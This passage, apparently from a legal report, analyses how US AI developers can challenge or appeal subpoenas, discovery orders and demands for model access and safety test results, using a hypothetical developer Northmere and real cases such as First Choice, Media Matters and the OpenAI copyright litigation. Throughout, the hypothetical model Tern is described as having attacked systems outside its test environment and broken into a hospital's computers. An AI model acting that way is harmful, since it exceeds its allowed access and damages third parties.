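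Some requests more closely resemble the demand in *First Choice*. Alabama asked OpenAI for the names of employees who had raised safety concerns, and employees may keep quiet if they expect the state to learn who they are. The state would reply that these employees are witnesses, and that reporting a fault to a manager is different from joining an advocacy group. Northmere would have a better case against a request for the names of the members of a coalition it had joined to oppose an AI bill. It could probably sue over that request alone, but it would still have to deal with the requests for test results in the usual way.

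*First Choice* may be more useful to evaluators than to developers. METR, a nonprofit that relies on donations, publishes findings that companies and officials may dislike, and the FTC's inquiry reportedly covers it. If the FTC demanded the names of METR's donors, METR could rely on the decision almost directly. A demand for its test records on a particular model would be harder to resist, because those records reveal little about who supports METR.

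For a developer, whether a credible threat of enforcement is enough for standing matters more than anything the Court decided. Most subpoenas warn of contempt or other penalties, so if a threat were enough, nearly every recipient of a state subpoena would have standing in federal court. The recipient would still need a plausible constitutional claim, such as that the demand was an unreasonable search. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) concludes that the relief available outside the First Amendment "remains to be developed". The law firm still expects the decision to give companies more leverage in negotiating sensitive requests, and says businesses facing state officials may find a federal court more receptive.

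A developer that wants to use this route against a state should probably act early. First Choice filed its lawsuit before Platkin went to state court. If Northmere waits until a state attorney general has asked a state judge to enforce a subpoena, the attorney general will have a stronger argument that the federal court should abstain.

### Demands issued in retaliation

A company can also argue that officials issued a demand to punish it for something it said. Media Matters for America, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, made this argument against the FTC. In 2023 the group reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, was showing companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi content. Musk threatened to sue, and officials in Texas and Missouri began investigating the group. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand.

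The demand covered the group's finances, editorial methods and communications, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, noted that the demand also covered the group's studies of online advertising and "all data sets and code" needed to reproduce them. An AI evaluator could receive a very similar request.

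Media Matters sued the FTC in June 2025. The FTC argued that the district court had no power to consider the constitutional claim unless the agency asked for enforcement. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected that argument, and on 15 August she barred the FTC from enforcing the demand while the case continued. She found that Media Matters would probably prove that the agency would not have issued the demand if it had not wanted to retaliate. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, calls it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block an agency in this way before enforcement.

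The FTC appealed and asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the injunction during the appeal. A divided panel refused on 23 October 2025 (Koenig, 2025, *Split DC Circ. Won't Lift Block On FTC's Media Matters Probe*). The court heard the full appeal on 13 April 2026, and its judges questioned the FTC's lawyer sharply (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe*). A week later the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters. It also withdrew demands to two other organisations that track misinformation, after settling related claims against advertisers (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others*).

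The Supreme Court decided *First Choice* nine days after the withdrawal, and Media Matters argued that the decision confirmed the district court's power to act. On 4 May, Media Matters announced a settlement in which the FTC promised never to issue it the same or a substantially similar demand (Koenig 2026, *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*). The October 2025 order therefore appears to be the last significant ruling. It reflects the panel's view of who was likely to win, so it carries less weight than a full decision on the appeal would have.

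The federal government supported First Choice's challenge to New Jersey's demand in the *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, while the FTC was resisting Media Matters' challenge to an FTC demand. These positions may be consistent. The FTC can point out that its targets eventually get a hearing before a federal judge, which was important to the reasoning in *Reisman*. But the *First Choice* opinion also relied on the harm a demand does before any hearing, and that harm is the same whether a state or federal official makes the demand.

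The FTC has dropped at least one other contested demand before a court ruled. The American Academy of Pediatrics sued in February 2026 over a demand concerning its statements on gender-affirming care for children. The docket in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission* (Hefter, 2026) shows that a judge heard the request for an injunction on 21 May and that the FTC withdrew the demand on 22 June, before any ruling on the request. The withdrawals gave the targets in these cases what they wanted but left few appellate decisions for later targets to cite.

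NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has continued its case against the FTC after the agency withdrew its subpoena. The FTC told the D.C. Circuit in August that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm from the withdrawn subpoena (Perlman (2026), in *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The judges heard the case on 6 October and asked NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm. The case also involves the terms of a merger settlement, so it may not produce a clear rule about subpoenas.

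In November 2026 another judge in Washington, Loren AliKhan, went further and halted a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding. The day after President Trump criticised one of ABC's comedians, the FCC had ordered eight of the network's television stations to apply early for new licences. TheWrap's *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* reports the FCC's objection that ABC and its owner Disney had sued "in the wrong court at the wrong time". AliKhan nevertheless found that they were likely to prove retaliation. ABC said that the proceeding was already affecting its decisions about election coverage and guests, according to Common Dreams' *Free Speech Advocates Say Ruling Against FCC Carries Lesson for Media Outlets*. The case differs from *Standard Oil* because of this evidence of present harm to speech. The company in *Standard Oil* complained mainly about the burden of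 defending itself.

A developer could bring the same kind of claim, because companies also have a right to criticise the government. Suppose Northmere's chief executive criticised the administration's AI policy on television, an FTC official replied online that the company would regret it, and the demand arrived a week later. Northmere would have a serious case, and an injunction could block the entire demand, including the requests for test results.

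The hospital break-in makes that claim much weaker. The FTC would have an obvious reason to investigate, regardless of what Northmere's chief executive had said. It could also point to its demands to other developers after similar incidents. To win, Northmere would need evidence that the agency had treated it differently or had shown little interest in the break-in until the interview.

### A subpoena, a daily fine and a duty to hire an auditor

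Northmere should petition the FTC to narrow its demand about the break-in, then wait to see whether the agency goes to court. If Northmere sued first, it would spend money and draw attention to the investigation, and a judge would probably dismiss the case. Waiting may even suit the company, since the FTC took more than two years to go to court over its demand to Match Group.

Northmere would have more options if a state attorney general sent the subpoena. Section 704 does not apply to state officials, but state law may let the company ask a state judge to quash the demand before the attorney general tries to enforce it, as New York law does. Under *First Choice*, the company could sue in federal court if the subpoena was already harming a First Amendment right. An objection based only on trade secrets would probably belong in state court.

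Daily fines strengthen a developer's case for early court review. If Congress gave an agency power to order tests of unreleased models, the agency could order Northmere to open Tern for testing within 14 days or owe $50,000 a day. If the agency then took as long to sue as the FTC did with Match Group, Northmere could owe about $40 million before a judge considered its objections. This closely resembles *Sackett*, so Northmere could almost certainly challenge the order at once. Northmere would be wise to first use any internal appeal the law required, since an agency that is still reconsidering its order can argue that its decision is not final.

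Very high fines could raise a separate constitutional problem. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that Minnesota could not set penalties so severe that railway companies would not dare to challenge a law in court. A fine of $50,000 a day would frighten a start-up, but a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount in about 80 seconds. A large developer would do better to rely on *Sackett*, which does not require it to show that the fines made a challenge practically impossible.

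An FTC order under section 6(b) falls between the subpoena and this imaginary order, because its daily penalties are modest and do not start immediately. In *FTC v. Claire Furnace* (1927), coal and steel companies tried to block orders to file monthly reports, and the Supreme Court made them wait for the government to sue. The decision predates the Administrative Procedure Act and is hard to reconcile with some of the reasoning in *Sackett*, but the Court cited it in *First Choice* without questioning it. Northmere would have a weak argument for early review until penalties start accumulating, and a reasonable one after that.

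The duty to hire an auditor comes directly from an Illinois statute, so Northmere has no agency decision to challenge. If it believed the audit requirement was unconstitutional, it could sue the state's attorney general in federal court before breaking the law. It would have to show that the statute covered it and that it faced a credible threat of enforcement. The requirement begins in January 2028, and a large developer that had started negotiating with auditors in late 2027 could probably meet that test. A lawsuit filed in early 2027 might be premature, especially if the company's revenue was close to the threshold.

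A developer that disputes what the Illinois Act means would have to ask an Illinois court for a declaration, because under *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1984) a federal court cannot order state officials to follow their own state's law. Northmere, for example, might accept that it needed an auditor but deny that the auditor could see its records of past incidents. The state court might refuse to rule until the attorney general had taken a position, because a disagreement between Northmere and its auditor is at first only between two private companies.

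## How does a court obtain model access and test results in a lawsuit?

A developer sued in the United States may have to give its opponent internal test results and, probably, a chance to test the model. Before trial, each side demands evidence from the other in a process called discovery. Judges rarely collect evidence themselves, but they resolve disputes between the two sides. Federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and most state courts have similar rules.

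Suppose the hospital whose computers Tern broke into sues Northmere in federal court for negligence. The hospital wants the transcripts of Northmere's tests, any reports by outside evaluators, and a week of access to Tern for its own expert.

### What the hospital can ask for

Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of information that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, as legal advice usually is. To judge proportionality, a court considers what is at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the evidence would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit.

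The hospital has to show that Northmere should have foreseen the break-in and taken more care. Earlier tests in which Tern attacked systems outside its test environment bear directly on that, so a judge would very likely order Northmere to produce them. Northmere could probably withhold its tests of whether Tern can help someone make a biological weapon, because they have little to do with the hospital's claim.

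Under Rule 34, Northmere normally has 30 days to answer a request for documents or electronic files. The rule covers anything in Northmere's "possession, custody, or control", including an evaluator's report it keeps on file. If the hospital doesn't know which tests exist, it can use Rule 30(b)(6) to question a witness whom Northmere must choose and prepare to testify for the company.

### Testing a live model

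Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's electronic information. That includes Tern's weights and software, and running the model is an obvious way to test them. The hospital therefore has a better legal basis for testing a model than the FTC, whose statute does not mention testing. The rule also allows tests on the other side's premises, such as Northmere's data centre.

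The committee that drafted this wording in 2006 cautioned that it did not create a routine right of direct access to an opponent's computer systems. In *In re Ford Motor Company* (2003), a federal appeals court set aside an order that gave a crash victim direct access to Ford's databases. The trial judge had not found that Ford failed to meet its discovery duties.

The hospital should therefore get the transcripts first and identify a question it cannot answer from them. If Northmere blamed the break-in on a badly worded instruction, the hospital could ask to run Tern again with the instruction corrected. A judge would be more likely to allow that than a week of open-ended exploration.

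The expert would need the version of Tern involved in the break-in, with the same tools and settings. Northmere has a duty to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and that duty would probably cover this version. Tern may behave differently from one run to the next, so the two sides should agree in advance on the number of runs.

### Evidence from outside evaluators

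Rule 45 lets the hospital's lawyers subpoena people who are not parties to the case, including evaluators. An evaluator usually has 14 days to object in writing. If it objects, it doesn't have to hand anything over until a judge orders it to, and the judge must protect it from significant expense. As with a government subpoena, a confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse the evaluator from complying, though the judge could limit who sees the material.

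Rule 45 also gives independent research some protection. A judge may cancel a subpoena for an expert's opinion if the opinion comes from a study that no party requested and does not describe the events in dispute. That would help METR if it had studied Tern on its own initiative before the break-in. It would help much less if Northmere had commissioned the study, or if METR had investigated the break-in, as it did the attack on Hugging Face.

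### Secured rooms and named experts

If Northmere fears that the hospital will leak its secrets, it can ask for a protective order under Rule 26(c). The judge can restrict documents to outside lawyers and approved experts, and can forbid anyone from using them outside the lawsuit. The hospital could not then give Northmere's test reports to a journalist, and could give them to the FTC only if the order allowed it.

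Source code usually gets stricter protection. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order under which the owner puts the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a locked room. The other side's experts cannot copy the code, but may ask for limited portions on paper. The owner may watch them to prevent unauthorised copying. It also learns the experts' names in advance, so it can object to someone who works for a competitor.

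OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement for its training data in September 2024, when news organisations were suing it for copyright infringement in New York. The organisations' experts would use OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco, known as the "sandbox". In a later motion for sanctions, the organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and stopped searches in progress, and that its engineers later erased programs and results from one of the machines.

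This is one side's account, but any developer that controls the computer can slow an inspection, even by accident. A judge who orders a test of Tern should specify the software, computing capacity and hours of access in advance, and stop Northmere from reading the expert's prompts.

### The 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The best-documented dispute over an AI company's records comes from the same litigation. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations and authors brought similar cases. One issue is how often ChatGPT "regurgitates" articles, or repeats them in its answers. The news organisations first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. In October 2025 they asked the court to order OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with users' identifying details removed.

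OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that might be relevant. In a letter sent after it lost the first round, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing identifying details would still leave private material, such as medical information and confidential source code. It also cited the news organisations' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, contained relevant material. OpenAI added that The Times had resisted handing over 82,150 of its own logs as disproportionate.

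The dispute went first to a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial matters for the district judge. On 7 November 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample within a week, or within seven days of finishing removing identifying details. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why that process and the existing protective order were inadequate. OpenAI had already spent two and a half months preparing the sample, which made it harder to object to the work involved.

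Wang also relied on a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce five million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had offered to produce those records without filtering them for relevance. The criticism was fair, but it did not show that Wang needed OpenAI's consent.

Wang refused to reconsider. She also ordered OpenAI to give the sample to the authors suing it, and OpenAI (2025) challenged that order in December. In its earlier objection to District Judge Sidney Stein, OpenAI (2025) had called the production "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever" ordered by a federal district court.

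On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld both of Wang's orders, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). A district judge can overturn such orders only if they are "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", and Stein found that they were neither, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. He wrote that Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

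Stein accepted that even conversations without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The whole sample is also needed to show how often failures happen, because a search that returns only the failures cannot show this. The hospital could use this argument to demand every run of a test on Tern, including those in which nothing went wrong. Its request would also raise fewer privacy concerns than the request for OpenAI's conversations, because Northmere's internal tests would normally contain no customers' conversations.

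OpenAI later used the sample this way. In a brief filed in October 2026, it said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

Getting usable data took longer than the rulings suggest. The News Plaintiffs said the sample OpenAI delivered on 15 December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang told OpenAI at a January hearing that the data was "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, 99 days after the request for an order and a week before the deadline for gathering factual evidence.

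In January, Wang largely rejected a series of requests by the plaintiffs to expand discovery, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. But in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these conversations as "recently discovered". The parties were to discuss privacy safeguards for them at a confidential settlement conference.

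### What a judge can do about a refusal

If Northmere ignores a request or answers it evasively, the hospital must try to resolve the dispute with the company before asking the judge to order Northmere to comply. Rule 37 sets out the consequences, which become much more serious once a party disobeys an order.

| What Northmere does | What the judge can do |
|---|---|
| Refuses a proper request | Order it to comply and usually make it pay the hospital's costs of seeking the order |
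| Disobeys the order | Treat disputed facts as proved, exclude evidence, enter judgment by default or hold it in contempt |
| Carelessly loses electronic records that cannot be replaced | Take steps to repair the harm to the hospital's case |
| Destroys electronic records to keep them from the hospital | Tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable, or enter judgment by default |

The Supreme Court approved one of these sanctions in *Insurance Corporation of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982). Foreign insurers argued that a Pennsylvania court had no power over them but repeatedly failed to produce documents that would help settle the question, so the trial judge treated the court's power as established. If Northmere disobeyed an order to produce transcripts of Tern's earlier attacks, a judge could similarly instruct the jury that Northmere knew Tern might attack outside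 systems.

The news organisations asked for a sanction like this in July 2026. They allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not readily search its training data and conversation logs, although it already had tools to do so. They also say it kept deleting conversations after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. They want the court to find that ChatGPT's conversations show "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. They also want it to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, which would prevent OpenAI from citing the figure of 24 verbatim outputs.

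In a statement, OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August, it denied in court violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot fully check either account, because much of the key testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion. Some of the visible figures look rounded up. According to the motion, OpenAI deleted or replaced 10% of the sample, but the two groups of conversations it describes come to about 9%. The claim that OpenAI obstructed questioning has firmer support, because Wang found that objections during a company witness's testimony had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the examination, and she ordered him to testify again.

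No ruling on the sanctions motion appears to have been public by early November. The publishers were also still waiting then for a ruling on whether the court could decide the copyright claims without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Judgment by default can cost far more than a regulator's fine. In 2021 a Connecticut state judge found the broadcaster Alex Jones liable by default after he failed to produce records in a defamation case. A jury later awarded $965 million to the plaintiffs, most of whom were relatives of people killed in the Sandy Hook school shooting. By comparison, the maximum penalty for a first violation of Illinois's audit law is $1 million. Judges usually reserve default for deliberate and serious disobedience.

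The threat depends on the value of the lawsuit. If the hospital had lost only $200,000, Northmere might accept a default to keep its tests secret, or pay the hospital to drop the case. The European Commission's fines depend on the provider's turnover, so a small loss to one customer does not limit them. Litigation is also expensive for the side seeking the evidence. The Los Angeles Times reported that The New York Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies.

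Treating a fact as proved also gives the court no new information about the model. The jury might have to accept that Northmere knew Tern was dangerous, even though nobody had tested whether it was. Contempt is more useful for obtaining a test, because daily fines would pressure Northmere to allow access to the model.

### Court experts and special masters

A judge who distrusts both sides' experts can appoint a neutral one under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must agree to serve and must report any findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath. In a civil case, the parties normally share the cost as the judge directs.

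Courts have used neutral experts to examine software. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), one company accused another of copying part of a program. The trial judge appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, to help him understand the code, and the appeals court approved the judge's use of Davis's advice.

A court-appointed expert could probably run an independent evaluation of Tern, but Rule 706 does not itself give the expert access to the model. The judge would also need to order Northmere to provide that access, most naturally under Rule 34. The judge might have as much trouble as the European Commission finding an experienced evaluator without ties to developers.

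A special master is someone a court appoints under Rule 53 to do part of its work, often a retired judge or an experienced lawyer. Without the parties' consent, a judge can normally use one before trial only for matters that the court's own judges cannot handle effectively and promptly. A master could supervise the test of Tern and settle daily disputes over software, computing time and which prompts were too dangerous to record. The master could also recommend that the judge hold Northmere in contempt.

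The master should not decide whether Northmere is liable. In *United States v. Microsoft* (1998), an appeals court removed law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master because the trial judge had in effect asked him to decide the central dispute.

A New Jersey case shows how a court can combine a special master with technical testing. In *State v. Chun* (2008), people accused of drunk driving challenged the reliability of a breath-testing machine. The manufacturer at first resisted releasing the source code, but software firms later examined it, and a special master heard evidence about their findings. The state's highest court accepted the machine as generally reliable but required changes to its software. A judge could use a similar arrangement for Tern, although testing a model whose answers vary would take more than reading code.

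### Safety tests in recent lawsuits

No US court appears to have publicly ordered a developer to give a litigant live access to a frontier model for a safety test. US courts also do not appear to have publicly ordered a developer to produce red-team reports, which describe deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, in a suit over harm from a chatbot or the Hugging Face breach. Some plaintiffs may still have obtained such reports privately, because companies often produce documents without a court order and protective orders keep them confidential.

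The closest known ruling concerns OpenAI's internal tests for regurgitation, part of a programme called Project Giraffe. The News Plaintiffs asked the court to make OpenAI produce any such tests made after the litigation began, or list those it was withholding as privileged. The court denied the request "without prejudice", which means they may ask again. The tests concerned copyright, but the dispute shows how a developer might resist producing safety tests. OpenAI argued that its analysis addressed a different question from the plaintiffs', though it acknowledged that the two were closely related. Northmere could make the same argument about a test that measured Tern's hacking skill but not its tendency to attack without instructions. A judge should probably reject that argument, because the hacking result would help show how much harm Northmere could have foreseen.

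Suits over chatbots and suicide could lead to the first clear ruling on safety evaluations. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that the company compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week. Records of those tests are plainly relevant to that allegation, and California's rules, like the federal ones, allow a party to test electronic information. The parents also asked for quarterly audits by an independent monitor, but these would be a remedy if they won, so they wouldn't provide evidence before trial.

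Settlements may delay court rulings on access to safety tests. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, so those cases are unlikely to produce such a ruling.

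## When can a US access order be appealed before final judgment?

A developer can usually appeal immediately if a federal judge orders it to obey an investigative subpoena. If the order comes during an ordinary lawsuit, the developer usually has to comply and wait until the case ends to appeal. This second rule has exceptions, but most of them are poorly suited to disputes about models.

### The final judgment rule

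Section 1291 of title 28 of the US Code lets appeals courts hear appeals from "all final decisions" of district courts, according to the text in the University of Iowa's *Courts of Appeal (Sections 1291-1296)*. A final decision is normally the judgment that ends the case. Moore (2023) quotes scholars who call the case law on this phrase "hopelessly complicated" and an "unacceptable morass", and criticizes the Supreme Court for neglecting the statute's wording. But the main rule for orders to produce evidence is fairly clear, and most of the difficulty is in the exceptions.

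The main rule for witnesses comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cobbledick v. United States* (1940). Several witnesses tried to appeal after a judge refused to cancel subpoenas ordering them to testify and bring documents to a federal grand jury, which decides whether to charge someone with a serious federal crime. The Court held that the refusal was not a final decision, so they could not appeal it. Justice Felix Frankfurter applied the usual objection to piecemeal appeals even to witnesses who are not parties to a case and so cannot join an appeal at the end of it.

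Frankfurter then explained why orders enforcing an agency's demands are different. His examples were cases in which the Interstate Commerce Commission had asked a court to make witnesses answer its questions. The agency runs the investigation, and the trial court decides only whether the witness must cooperate. The U.S. Supreme Court said that once the trial court has given the order, "there remains nothing for it to do". An appeal may delay the agency's investigation but does not interrupt a trial.

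An agency that loses can appeal too. In *Penfield v. SEC* (1947), the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted a judge to jail a company officer until he produced records it had subpoenaed. The judge fined him instead. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge's refusal to jail him was final and that the agency could appeal it.

If the FTC obtains an order for Tern's unredacted evaluation results, Northmere can therefore appeal without first disobeying it, and has 60 days to do so because a federal agency is a party. If the hospital obtains an order for the same results in its negligence suit, Northmere normally has to hand them over and appeal after the trial. The order that made OpenAI produce 20 million conversations was the same kind as the hospital's.

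Northmere can therefore appeal early if an agency subpoenas the results before suing, but normally cannot if the agency sues in federal court first and then requests them through discovery. Few authorities could avoid an early appeal by suing first, because they usually need the records to find out whether they have a case.

An enforcement order is also not final until the judge has settled its terms. Suppose a judge rules that the FTC may test Tern but asks a special master to recommend the hours, the software and the security rules. Northmere would probably have to wait for the judge to decide those details before it could appeal. Orders for live access will need more of this detail than orders for documents, so the right to an immediate appeal may be somewhat less useful to developers in the cases where they have the most to lose.

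### Disobeying in order to appeal

To appeal an access order during a lawsuit or grand jury investigation, a person must usually refuse to comply and risk contempt. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Ryan* (1971), a grand jury had subpoenaed the records of five companies doing business in Kenya. Ryan, who controlled the records, argued that collecting them would be a heavy burden that no later appeal could undo.

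The Court unanimously answered that the subpoena's recipient could avoid the burden by refusing to comply, arguing that the subpoena was unreasonable when the government tried to have him held in contempt, and appealing if he lost. The same reasoning defeats a developer that seeks an immediate appeal because preparing a secure test environment will occupy its engineers for a month.

The threat of punishment discourages weak appeals. According to an Eighth Circuit opinion published by FindLaw, it makes the objector weigh its chances of success against the penalty. The opinion also quotes another appeals court's view that self-interest sharply reduces the number of appeals brought only to gain time. The threat deters a witness who faces jail more than a company that can afford the fine.

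Whether a party to the lawsuit can appeal before final judgment also depends on the kind of contempt. A judge uses civil contempt to make someone obey, for example by fining Northmere $100,000 for each day it withholds the results. The fines stop when the company complies. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, so Northmere might owe a fixed $1 million even if it produced the results the next morning. Before imposing a penalty that large, the court would have to give Northmere the protections of a criminal trial, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

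A party can appeal a criminal contempt order immediately. Federal courts generally make a party wait until the end of the case to appeal a civil contempt order, because they treat civil contempt as just another step in the lawsuit. Witnesses who are not parties can appeal either kind immediately. The Supreme Court has not stated the rule for parties consistently. In 2009 it wrote that a party can appeal directly "at least when" the contempt amounts to criminal punishment, but in a footnote to a 1992 opinion it described appeals from contempt without distinguishing between civil and criminal contempt.

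A careful company should assume the stricter version. Civil contempt would then be the worst outcome for Northmere, since it would be fined every day and still be unable to appeal before final judgment. At $100,000 a day, an 18-month wait for judgment would cost about $55 million. If Northmere complied after a week to stop the fines, it would have paid $700,000 and still lost its secrecy.

The judge could instead impose another sanction for disobedience, such as treating disputed facts as proved. Northmere would keep its results secret and could challenge the sanction after judgment, but it would very likely lose the trial first.

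The hospital cannot use contempt in this way. If the judge refuses to let the hospital's expert test Tern, the hospital has no order to disobey. It must go to trial without the test or try one of the discretionary routes.

Disobeying an enforcement order is a poor way to challenge it. Ryan could attack the subpoena in contempt proceedings because he had no earlier right to appeal, but Northmere could have appealed the enforcement order directly. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that contempt proceedings do not reopen the legal or factual basis of such an order. If Northmere refused to comply after the 60-day appeal period had passed, it could still argue that it was unable to produce the results, but probably not that the FTC had no right to them.

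### The collateral order doctrine

Courts sometimes treat an order as final even though the lawsuit continues. The doctrine comes from *Cohen v. Beneficial Industrial Loan Corp.* (1949), in which the Supreme Court allowed an immediate appeal over whether a shareholder suing a company had to post security for the company's legal costs. To qualify, an order must conclusively settle the disputed question, the question must be important and separate from the merits of the case, and the right at stake must be one that an appeal after final judgment could not protect.

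Northmere would rely mainly on the last condition, because no appeals court can undo the disclosure. The leading case on that argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mohawk Industries, Inc. v. Carpenter* (2009). Carpenter, a former shift supervisor, said that Mohawk had fired him after he reported that it employed undocumented immigrants. He asked for information about a meeting at which the company's lawyer had allegedly pressed him to take back his report. The trial judge agreed that attorney-client privilege covered the information, but found that Mohawk had given up the privilege through what it said in another lawsuit. Mohawk argued that disclosure would permanently destroy the confidentiality.

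The Court held that Mohawk could not appeal yet. If the trial judge was wrong, an appeals court could later order a new trial without the privileged evidence. The justices admitted that this would not fully repair the damage. But they considered whether the whole category of orders needs immediate appeals, rather than whether one company would suffer, and concluded that routine appeals over privilege would take up too much of the courts' time. They also expected litigants to demand immediate appeals over other kinds of sensitive information.

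A developer's trade secrets are this sort of sensitive information, and the law protects them less than a client's conversations with a lawyer. Judges regularly require companies to produce trade secrets under a protective order. An appeal before final judgment over Tern's evaluation results would almost certainly fail.

Northmere has a better argument for an immediate appeal if the order requires a copy of the weights. A company that loses its privilege mainly risks losing the lawsuit, and a new trial can fix that. If the weights leaked, Northmere would lose most of the value of its product, whatever happened in court. The U.S. Supreme Court partly addressed this point too in *Mohawk*, where it accepted that some disclosures have effects beyond the case but said that protective orders can limit them. Northmere would have to persuade a court that orders to copy weights are a separate category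 and that no protective order is good enough. It might succeed if it could show that the hospital's expert couldn't store the weights safely, but then the more natural remedy would be to keep them in Northmere's data centre.

The justices did not decide whether the government can use the doctrine to protect some of its own privileges. That question could matter if Northmere's files contained classified findings from CAISI tests. Any such right would belong to the government, which might choose not to use it.

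The majority also noted that Congress had authorised the Court to create new rights of appeal through formal rule-making. Justice Clarence Thomas would have relied on that alone and stopped extending *Cohen* case by case. Developers who want a general right to appeal access orders would probably have a better chance asking the committees that draft the federal rules than bringing another test case.

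### When someone else holds the results

The owner of evidence cannot defy a production order and appeal the contempt ruling if someone else holds the evidence and prefers to obey. *Perlman v. United States* (1918) created an exception for such owners. A court had kept Perlman's exhibits after a patent suit, and a judge ordered the custodian to give them to a grand jury. The Supreme Court let Perlman appeal immediately because he had nothing to withhold and the custodian had no reason to go to jail for him.

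Northmere seems to be in the same position if a court orders METR to hand over its unredacted findings on Tern. The Eleventh Circuit (2024) says the rule exists because the third party is presumed not to have enough at stake to risk contempt. A small nonprofit like METR has little reason to pay daily fines to protect a developer's secrets.

Even so, the exception is unlikely to help if Northmere is itself a party to the lawsuit. The Second Circuit (2020) dismissed an appeal by a man who wanted to protect his communications with a psychotherapist, because he was a party and could appeal after judgment. The opinion, published by FindLaw, cites similar decisions from the Ninth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits. The Ninth Circuit applies the exception only when neither the person claiming the privilege nor the person holding the material is a party. If the hospital subpoenaed METR in its suit against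 Northmere, Northmere would normally have to wait until final judgment to appeal. Northmere would have a stronger claim to an immediate appeal if the subpoena came from a lawsuit between the hospital and its insurer.

The evaluator must also have no stake of its own. In the Third Circuit's *Pace-O-Matic, Inc. v. Eckert, Seamans Cherin & Mellott LLC* (2026), an electronic game maker sued its former law firm for secretly representing a competing casino. A judge ordered the firm to produce documents that the casino said were privileged. The casino, which was not a party to the case, appealed, but the appeals court dismissed the appeal because the firm had its own reasons to resist the order. The documents might increase the firm's liability, and the firm had claimed a separate protection for its own work on them. The decision does not bind later panels, but it relies on several earlier decisions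 that do.

METR might likewise resist a subpoena because it wants to keep its test prompts secret. A court could then find that METR had enough reason to risk contempt, and dismiss Northmere's appeal. The developer's own right to appeal therefore weakens as the evaluator resists more strongly. That makes some sense if the evaluator goes as far as contempt, but METR could also object for a month and then comply.

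Northmere might also lack the right kind of objection. The Third Circuit describes *Perlman* as protecting privilege holders, whereas the Eighth Circuit opinion on FindLaw quotes an older description that includes any "other interest" in the documents. A trade secret fits the second description better. Bloomberg Law's *Early Appeals of Some Privileged Productions May Be at Risk* warns that *Mohawk* raises questions about the future of the *Perlman* exception, but the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Krane*, also on FindLaw, that the exception survives.

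A hopeless appeal may still delay access. The trial judge in the casino's case suspended the production order during the appeal. The casino appealed in 2024, and the court did not dismiss the appeal until February 2026, so the documents stayed secret for more than a year. Northmere would need only eight weeks to release Tern. A judge should therefore consider how plausible the appeal is before suspending an order for model access.

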